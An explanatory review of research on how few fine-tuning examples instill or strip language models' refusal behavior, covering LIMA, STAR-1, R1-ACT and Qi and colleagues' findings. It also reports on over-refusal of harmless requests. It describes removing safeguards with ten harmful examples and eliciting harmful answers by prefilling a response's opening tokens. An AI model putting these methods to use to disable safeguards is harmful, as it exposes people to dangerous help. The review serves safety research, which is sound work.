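# How few fine-tuning examples suffice to instill or strip safety behavior

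## What fine-tuning on a few examples means

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines harmful requests. A small dataset can be enough to build a capable assistant or to weaken an existing one's refusals. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a capable assistant on 1,000 examples. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used ten examples to remove much of the refusal behavior of two finished assistants. Researchers disagree about why so little data is enough, and their disagreement hinges on details of how training and testing work.

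### From raw text to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts raw text well. The result is called a base model. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both.

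Ten fine-tuning examples, or even a thousand, are few compared with the data used to train Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by two shorter stages of 50 to 100 billion tokens each. They then began turning the models into assistants. For the smaller of their two reasoning models, they used about 2.27 million requests with responses and went through the set twice. Some 89,600 of those requests, about 4%, came from safety datasets.

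Training on requests with responses goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning. Each example pairs a request $x_i$ with the response $y_i$ that the model should give, and training lowers a single number, the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $m$ for the number of examples, and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability the model gives to the target response $y_i$ given the request $x_i$. The loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target responses. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens. Suppose the model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

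Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the target response, using the request only as context. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for instance, describes safety training that computes the loss only on the assistant's tokens. The loss formula doesn't refer to safety, so the same procedure teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or comply with them, depending on what the target responses do.

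Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on instructions, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning. The reward model learns from people's comparisons of responses to predict which one they would prefer. The assistant then generates its own responses, with no fixed target response, and training makes those the reward model rates highly more probable. Safety tuning, meaning any training after pretraining that makes a model decline or redirect harmful requests, can use supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

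Experimenters with modest hardware often train low-rank adapters. As Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, this method freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which together typically have less than 1% as many parameters as the model.

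### Counting "few"

Training usually processes a dataset in batches of examples. For each batch, it computes a small change to the weights that would lower the loss on that batch, then makes the change. Each update is called a gradient step, and one pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

If a model is fine-tuned on 100 examples in batches of 10, one pass takes 10 gradient steps and 5 passes take 50. If the average response is 200 tokens long, the loss covers 20,000 tokens per pass, or 100,000 over 5 passes. With batches of 50, 5 passes take only 10 steps, although the model trains on the same text. The number of examples limits how much the model can learn from the data, but the number of steps and the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, have more to do with how far the weights can move.

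Published runs vary widely in these counts. The table includes one run from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study of measurement discussed again below. Where a source gives no step count, the figure is calculated from the other columns.

| Run | Examples | Batch size | Passes | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
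| Qi and colleagues, smallest run on Llama 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 | 32 | 15 | about 470 |
| Fraser and colleagues, open models | 14,624 | 64 | 5 | about 1,140 |
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | several per sequence | 128 sequences | 1 | 3,543 |

The last row has no clear example count because the training packs up to eight documents into one sequence. Examples also vary in length. The 1,000 examples of Zhou and colleagues come to roughly 750,000 tokens, since many of the responses are long how-to articles. Fraser and colleagues cut two datasets to the same number of examples, but one had longer texts, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service charged $37.95 for a run on it and $17.42 for a run on the other. The service also capped the batch size at 32, half the size the researchers used on their own machines, so each pass through the same number of examples took about twice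 as many steps.

Instead of counting examples, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program has access to a model's weights. (The hypothesis is that pretraining supplies nearly all knowledge and ability, and later training only picks a format and style.) The program may contain compressed training data, adapter weights or a prompt, so all three can be compared in bits. No method can compute the true minimum, but any working program gives an upper bound. The experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and a program of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one small photograph, was enough for strong performance on some tasks. They did not measure refusal, so the figure is not an estimate of the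 size of a refusal habit.

### How researchers score safety

A safety test starts with a list of harmful requests sorted by category, such as fraud or malware. Qi and colleagues wrote 30 requests for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, 330 in all. SORRY-Bench, the test set that Fraser and colleagues used, has 440 requests in 44 categories. Sorting the requests lets researchers check for cross-category transfer, a change of behavior on categories absent from the fine-tuning data.

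The model under test responds to every request, and a second model, the judge, labels a response harmful if it fulfils the request. The harmful-response rate is the share of responses labelled harmful. If 66 of 330 responses are labelled harmful, the rate is 20%.

That fraction depends on which responses count. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. *DataShield* (2026) uses the same scale but counts both 4s and 5s. SORRY-Bench uses a yes-or-no judgment of whether the response substantially helps with the request. Such choices can change a result severalfold. Using one set of 1-to-5 scores, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only 5s did.

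They also ran eight judges on identical outputs from two Llama models under an attack that adds a disruptive string to the request. The judges' attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable, and another rated it as less vulnerable. With all eight judges, a second attack, which suppresses refusal inside the model, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the first. A gap of three points may therefore reflect the choice of judge, though large effects hold across judges.

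Judges err in both directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 responses with human labels. A specialized classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general-purpose models raised few false alarms but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which uses 6,442 human-verified labels, finds that on adversarial tests judges instead overstated the success of attacks and did only slightly better than chance on average. A reported rate is hard to interpret unless the study names its judge and has checked it against human labels.

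A model that refuses everything also has a low harmful-response rate, but it is useless. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal by running a separate set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counting the refusals. XSTest, a common test set, contains 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the over-refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses directly or indirectly, averaged over XSTest and a larger set named OR-Bench. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the older sets as close to saturated for the current models it tested, so a good score on them no longer distinguishes those models from one another.

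### How much the scores vary

In June 2025, Fraser and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested whether repeating the same experiment gives the same number when the test set and judge stay fixed. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general-purpose instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With some additional runs, this produced 150 saved models.

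On the open models, fine-tuning on either dataset raised the harmful-response rate substantially under every seed, but the size of the rise varied. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed alone, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. Part of that spread comes from randomness in how models choose each token, which is controlled by a setting called temperature. At zero, the model takes the most probable token. At 0.7, five tests of the same model gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. Higher temperature raised the average rate for the Llama models and made no visible difference for Mistral.

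In an additional experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the datasets with Llama's own answers to the same questions, and fine-tuning did far less damage. So the damage came mainly from something in the content or format of the datasets' original answers, not from updating the weights in itself.

The averages also don't show how much a model's response to a single request can vary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with varying seeds and temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Even at temperature zero, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because of rounding in the hardware and partly because of noise in the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were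 by far the least stable.

Fine-tuning may also limit what a model is able to write. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same institute, trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with bare letters too. The judge flagged many of these letters as unsafe. For one model, the share of responses flagged as unsafe rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and at least part of that rise seems to reflect lost coherence rather than a greater willingness to help with harm. The choice of test set could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model scored as safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of more plainly malicious requests.

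The two Canadian studies disagree on whether longer training increases harmful responses. In the earlier study, the harmful-response rate rose or stayed level with more passes through the data. In the later one, it mostly rose over the first two passes and then fell back. The studies used different models, datasets and judges, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The effects of fine-tuning are also harder to isolate in commercial models. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model's harmful-response rate fell, and they suspect that the provider applies safeguards during or after fine-tuning. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* notes that a refusal in such a product can come from a filter on the request, the model itself, or a filter on the finished response. A single refusal rate doesn't distinguish between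 these sources. Open models therefore give cleaner evidence of what fine-tuning does to a model, even if they are usually smaller.

### The question and its three readings

There are several possible explanations for why so few examples suffice to instill or strip safety behavior. Safety may depend on a small number of abstract distinctions, so that a few examples are enough to settle how the model treats each one. Safety tuning may also change the model only slightly, so that a little further training easily undoes it. Or a small dataset may select among behaviors that the model can already produce.

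## The case that safety comes down to a few abstract categories

A harmful request can concern almost anything and take almost any wording, so a few hundred examples cover only a small fraction of what a model should decline. If a model trained on them also refuses requests that weren't in the data, it must be responding to something the new requests share with the old ones, such as an intent to injure someone. According to the few-categories view, the base model already sorts requests by a small number of abstract distinctions like this, because people draw them constantly in pretraining text.

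A standard result in learning theory gives a sense of how much this prior sorting could save. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set of rules $H$, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits all its training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule errs on at most a share $\epsilon$ of new cases once the number of examples $m$ satisfies

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

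If a model already draws eight yes-or-no distinctions and has to learn only which of them call for refusal, there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules, and 86 examples are enough to keep errors to 10% with 95% confidence. If the model had to learn separately whether to refuse each of 440 kinds of request, the same calculation would give about 3,080 examples. These numbers are only illustrative, because fine-tuning doesn't meet the calculation's assumptions exactly. The guarantee also applies only when new cases come from the same mix as the training examples. Refusing new requests about familiar kinds of harm is therefore weaker evidence that safety comes down to a few abstract categories than refusing requests from harm categories that the training data left out.

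### Eighty answers on sensitive topics

An early example is OpenAI's *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021), which fine-tuned GPT-3 models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters on 80 questions with professionally written answers. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive categories, including terrorism, health and relationships, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. Yet 70 of the 80 questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and only ten targeted categories where the model had done badly. The whole dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), while GPT-3's training data was 570 gigabytes, nearly five million times as much.

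Human raters scored answers to 40 test questions from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the intended positions, without knowing which model had written each answer. Scores improved in every category, and the largest models improved most. Since 34 of the 40 questions had no close counterpart in the training set, the models were not simply repeating answers. Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These produced less toxic text than the original models but more toxic text than the models trained on the 80 answers, so good writing explains only part of the effect.

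The improvement was uneven. Average ratings rose from 2.38 to 3.58 on political questions and from 3.04 to 4.23 on relationships, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. A single general distinction between acceptable and unacceptable answers would probably have raised the ratings by more similar amounts. Also, the raters were judging an answer's stance rather than whether the model refused to help. In pilot runs on the largest model, punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly leveled off at around 60 examples, which suggests that the model needed very little data to learn the format. Solaiman and Dennison thought the method could in theory support nearly any position, and suspected that the models were extrapolating from similar text in the pretraining data. That explanation fits the selection reading at least as well as the few-categories reading.

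In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) returned to the idea of broad transfer with far more training. They rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations, and it beat a baseline trained with the same amount of compute on 44 of 53 evaluations. A model that practiced these traits only in health conversations also improved on tests of deception and of gaming a task's scoring. This is evidence that good behavior can spread between domains. But the health conversations took up 5% of the training compute, according to the full paper of the same title (2026), so the experiment leaves open whether a few dozen examples would be enough. Anthropic has pursued a related idea by training on ethical advice.

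### Thirteen refusals in a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 examples, only 13 of which contained toxic or malicious requests. The researchers wrote responses that partly or fully rejected these requests and explained why. When tested on 30 sensitive prompts, LIMA responded safely to 24 (80%), including six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the 20 milder ones. Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate precisely, since six safe responses out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

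LIMA was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user described slipping something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a drug. The user didn't mention a crime, so the harm had to be inferred from the situation. A model that had learned an abstract category of harm should do better on such cases. Later models show a similar weakness. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 frontier models generally refused explicit harmful requests but refused far less often when they had to infer the harmful aim, even though they could often infer it.

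It is also unclear how much the 13 examples contributed. Zhou and colleagues do not report training a version of LIMA without them, and their experiments on data quantity and quality measured helpfulness rather than safety. Some of the 24 safe responses might be due to the other 987 examples, which taught the model to write like a considerate assistant.

They did make this kind of comparison for other behaviors. Adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the training set raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. Adding six examples with formatting requirements enabled the model to write a structured marketing plan, although no training example contained one. A model can clearly generalize from a handful of examples, but in these experiments the examples taught it how to organize a response.

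Zhou and colleagues drew a similar conclusion. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many kinds of text it can already write. If so, a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model. As evidence, they report that people judged the response from their model LIMA to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Annotators also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much data did not improve quality, but using more varied prompts and better responses did.

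The hypothesis is about style and format, and it could be true of a model with no notion of harm. The few-categories reading also requires that pretraining give the model a usable way to sort requests into harmful and harmless. Otherwise, a refusal is just another format, and 13 examples might teach the model to use it whenever a request contains certain words. Later researchers have tested and formalized the hypothesis, but LIMA's safety results can't settle whether the model learned to refuse harmful requests as a category or requests that contain certain words.

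### A few hundred safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, ran the comparison that LIMA lacked. They took 20,000 general-purpose examples from Alpaca and added either no safety examples or between 100 and 2,000. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. They trained low-rank adapters on LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, with similar results for all three.

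The smaller LLaMA model, trained without safety examples, gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 100 safety examples, about 0.5% of the data, began to lower the harmfulness scores, and adding 500 to 1,000 lowered them substantially. These scores came from a model trained to rate harm from 0 to 4, so they can't be converted into harmful-response rates, but scores from OpenAI's content moderation tool followed the same pattern. The safety examples had little effect on the model's general ability, as its scores on three question-answering benchmarks stayed within a point of those of the model trained without them.

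With 2,000 safety examples, however, over-refusal became severe. The test used 50 harmless prompts, including questions about killing weeds and shooting a photo, and the model treated more than half of them as unsafe. If the training had taught the model what makes a request harmful, more training should not have made it worse at recognizing harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few harmless prompts that sound dangerous. That is plausible, since a model trained on data that mostly pairs alarming words with refusals may learn to react to the words rather than the harm. It would also mean that the examples alone were not enough to teach the abstract distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

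The wording of the training requests also affected how safe the model became. Bianchi and colleagues made their harmful instructions by rewriting questions, so that a question about how to break into a house became an instruction to write a guide to it. Training on the original questions made the model's responses to harmful instructions safer, but less so than training on the instructions or on an even mix of the two. The model's refusals therefore seem to have depended partly on grammatical form, since a model that had learned to refuse a category of harm should treat two wordings of the same request alike.

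The experiment was not designed to test transfer to new harm categories. The safety examples were a random sample of 2,000 from a large collection of attempts to provoke harmful responses, and the researchers did not label their test requests by kind of harm. The test requests were new to the model, but the safety examples may well have covered the same kinds of harm.

More recent datasets are designed to prevent over-refusal from the start. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) introduces a set of 2,400 examples that includes requests meant to counter it. The paper uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find features that are active more often on safety data than on general data. It then selects examples to cover those features. If safety depended on a few distinctions, such wide coverage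 would seem largely unnecessary, although many narrow features could still be parts of a few broad categories.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering. This makes them better at mathematics and programming, but many open reasoning models readily comply with harmful requests. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct this with 1,000 examples.

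The researchers began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They sorted these into eight harm categories, including self-harm, privacy and criminal behavior, and wrote a safety policy for each category. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then generated a chain of reasoning and an answer for each instruction using the relevant policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples received full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the most heavily represented sources and categories.

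Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. With a batch size of 128 and five passes through the data, this took only about 40 gradient steps. They report the percentage of safe responses on four test sets. The table shows the harmful-response rate, which is 100% minus that figure, and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Harmful-response rate before | After | Reasoning score before | After |
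|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.2% | 9.7% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7 billion | 54.6% | 6.7% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8 billion | 44.3% | 5.4% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14 billion | 35.5% | 4.4% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 billion | 31.6% | 3.9% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The harmful-response rate fell by 40 percentage points on average, while reasoning performance fell by about one point. The drop in harmful responses is much larger than the few points by which the choice of judge might shift a result.

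Which examples were used mattered more than how many. Wang and colleagues compared their dataset, STAR-1, with SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples, on the two smallest models. After training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, the models gave harmful responses 33% of the time on average, and training on all 40,000 lowered the rate only to 29%. Training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples lowered it to 8%. When the researchers instead chose 1,000 examples with middling scores from their own collection, the rate was 20%. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff (2025)* describes a selection method that reached about the same level of safety with 700 examples as training on a full set of 40,000. Two other selection methods needed 5,616 and 21,566 examples to get similar results.

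These comparisons give mixed support to the few-categories reading. The tiny gain from 40 times as much SafeChain data fits the view that a model soon learns whatever general lesson a dataset contains. But if the examples only pointed out a distinction that the model already draws, any clear set of refusals should work nearly as well as any other. Wang and colleagues also trained models on just the answers from their examples, without the reasoning. The smallest model's harmful-response rate was then 45.9%, compared with 9.7% for the full examples. The difference was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model, at 10.5% and 5.4%. The small model apparently needed examples that showed how to apply a policy step by step, and a count of 1,000 examples understates how much instruction they contained.

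STAR-1 also caused over-refusal. Across two models, only 68.9% of harmless borderline prompts got a response that wasn't an over-refusal. Wang and colleagues wrote harmless variants of the harmful requests and added as many as 915 of them to the training data. This raised the share to 78.1%, but the average rate of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. So even with examples of both, the models still had trouble telling harmful requests from similar harmless ones. The researchers also spread the training data over eight broad harm categories, so we can't tell from the low harmful-response rates what would happen if a category were left out.

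### Whether the distinction exists before safety tuning

On this reading, the model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before safety tuning. Bianchi and colleagues found some evidence for this. They took instructions to argue for hateful or controversial claims and rephrased them as questions about whether the model agreed. All their models responded more safely to the questions than to the instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples rejected the claims when asked about them, though it argued for them when instructed to.

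This separates telling right from wrong in a response from acting on the difference, because the model could give a disapproving answer before any safety example had taught it to refuse. A few hundred examples might then only have to connect an existing judgment to a new behavior, a much smaller task than teaching the judgment. There are simpler explanations, though. In ordinary text, people asked whether they believe a bigoted claim often deny it, so the wording alone may have prompted the safe answers. The model had also trained on Alpaca, whose answers came from a closed commercial model, and may have picked up some of that model's attitudes. And the questions covered only hateful and controversial opinions, so they provide little evidence about fraud or malware.

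A more direct test came from *R1-ACT* (2025), by Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues. They gave several models 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests and asked whether each was harmful. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the words "harmful" and "benign". Reasoning models did about as well on both measures as ordinary assistants of similar size. Yet two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, complied with 80.2% and 82.7% of the harmful requests in a separate test. (These rates are higher than those in the table above because the test requests and the scoring differed.)

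The researchers then began each prompt with an instruction to decide whether the request was harmful before responding. Without any training, this lowered compliance to 54.6% and 51.0%. The models evidently had some ability to recognize harm that they were not using. To make them use it by default, the researchers trained them on 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with reasoning that explicitly assesses harm before any attempt at a solution. The examples averaged 171 tokens, about half the length of those in STAR-1, and improved safety more than earlier methods. The same group's follow-up paper, *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), again used 1,000 supervised examples to change how the models reason. It reports strong safety across model sizes, and results that also hold for question answering, summarization and multilingual use.

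The experiments in *R1-ACT* are the best support here for the few-categories reading, because they measure what the model can distinguish separately from what it does. But they test only the broad distinction between harmful and benign, so they don't show whether the model divides harm into a few categories or many. Recognizing harm was also not always enough, since models told to assess requests first still complied with about half of the harmful ones. The results also fit the selection reading, which holds that a model that can both assess a request and simply carry it out needs only a few examples to favor one response over the other.

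## The case that safety tuning is a thin layer

A small dataset can also remove refusals. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to train a model to decline harmful requests, yet a few gradient steps on harmful examples can undo most of that training. On the thin-layer view, refusals disappear this quickly because safety tuning makes a small correction to a pretrained model that can already answer nearly any request, and further training only has to disturb that correction.

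The argument depends on a few gradient steps changing the model only slightly. Five or ten steps are unlikely to rebuild how it interprets requests or composes answers. If refusing depended on many parts of the model working together, such a small change should leave most refusals in place.

### Ten harmful examples

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with responses that fulfilled them. Each run made five passes through its data. The table shows the rate of harmful responses to 330 test requests that did not overlap with the training examples.

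| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on Llama took just five gradient steps, so Qi and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the time made only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

Most of the effect came from the first few examples. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples did nearly as much as 100, and the small dip at 50 was six requests out of 330. Llama leveled off by 50 examples. This plateau makes more sense if the first examples disable something that all refusals share. If each example removed the refusals for only one kind of request, the rate should have kept climbing as the examples covered more kinds. For Llama, though, larger datasets also meant more gradient steps (25 for 50 examples and 50 for 100),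 so the rise from 50% to 80% may be due as much to longer training as to the extra examples.

Other assistants of that period were vulnerable too. Fraser and colleagues cite a report that fine-tuning on 340 examples removed GPT-4's safeguards. Researchers later removed refusals by training on a single prompt.

### Damage from harmless data

Harmful examples aim straight at refusals. The thin-layer reading gains more from cases in which nobody was trying to remove anything. Qi and colleagues also trained the two assistants for one pass on ordinary instruction data. With Alpaca, the harmful-response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. With Dolly, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, with each dataset.)

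Fine-tuning on every harmless dataset seemed to weaken both assistants' refusals more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the developers' safety data may have covered these categories less well, or that the pretraining text may be the cause. Either way, the pattern doesn't fit the idea that safety tuning is a layer equally thick across categories, or that a single general distinction underlies all refusals.

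Adding safe examples to the training data gave partial protection. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. With Alpaca, 250 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and 1,000 lowered it no further. Neither mixture restored the model's original rate, but 50 refusals offset most of the effect of 100 harmful examples. The model already gave refusals a high probability, so a few examples may have been enough to preserve many of them.

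### The first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, proposed a mechanism for this fragility: safety tuning mainly changes how a response begins. They compared a Llama 2 assistant and a Gemma assistant with the base models underneath them. For each of the 330 test requests, they took a harmful answer from a model without safeguards and ran it through both versions. At each position $k$ in the answer, they measured how far apart the two versions' predictions were:

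$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and the sum runs over every possible next token $v$. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the assistant gives the refusal token a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.50, the divergence is about 0.005.

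For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Once a harmful answer had begun, the assistant's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety tuning.

In a separate test, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its response with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who open with a refusal rarely go on to help, so pretraining is enough to teach a model how to continue a refusal. Safety tuning then only has to supply the opening. The Llama assistant began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the test requests.

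Common training methods do little to extend the change deeper into the answer. Lowering the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the whole answer 500 times less likely, even if nothing else changes. In supervised fine-tuning, people hardly ever write examples that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward model would penalize.

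Safety tuning is weak once a response gets past its opening. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama assistant gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. When they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

The same mechanism could explain why fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly. A safety-tuned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, and improbable tokens dominate the loss. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. Training therefore makes its largest corrections at the opening, where the refusals are. When Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama assistant on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Its predictions changed most for the first few tokens.

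Training on harmless data may weaken refusals in a similar way. The assistant had learned to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but many datasets go straight to the answer. Training on them also produces large corrections to the opening words, which may disturb refusals by accident. The timing fits this explanation. When the model was trained on dialogue summaries, its harmful-response rate reached 22.1% after ten gradient steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

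### Training beyond the opening

If shallow training causes the fragility, deeper training should reduce it. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained the Llama assistant further on 256 harmful requests, using responses that start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The retrained model differed from the base model well into a harmful answer, and its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives harmful-response rates.

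| Test | Original assistant | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

Deeper training nearly eliminated the weakness to supplied openings and removed most of the damage from harmless data. But 100 harmful examples still brought the rate above 50%, so token-level shallowness can't fully explain why deliberate removal works.

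The researchers also changed the fine-tuning procedure so that it strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of a response and only weakly limited changes to later ones. Training on the 100 harmful examples then raised the Llama assistant's rate of harmful answers to only 4.6%, compared with 86.2% when the weak limit applied at every position. This is good evidence that the opening of a response determines what follows. The modified procedure works as a safeguard only if whoever does the fine-tuning agrees to use it.

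Newer papers disagree about whether safety tuning has to be shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that next-token training makes it shallow whatever the alignment method, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive stronger corrections. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related proof that once a response has begun as a refusal, the rest is so predictable that later tokens provide little training signal.

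Other results suggest that training can overcome this tendency. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard version. The difference persisted between token positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current safety tuning shallow, but trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The resulting changes spread across the assessment and peaked near the decision.

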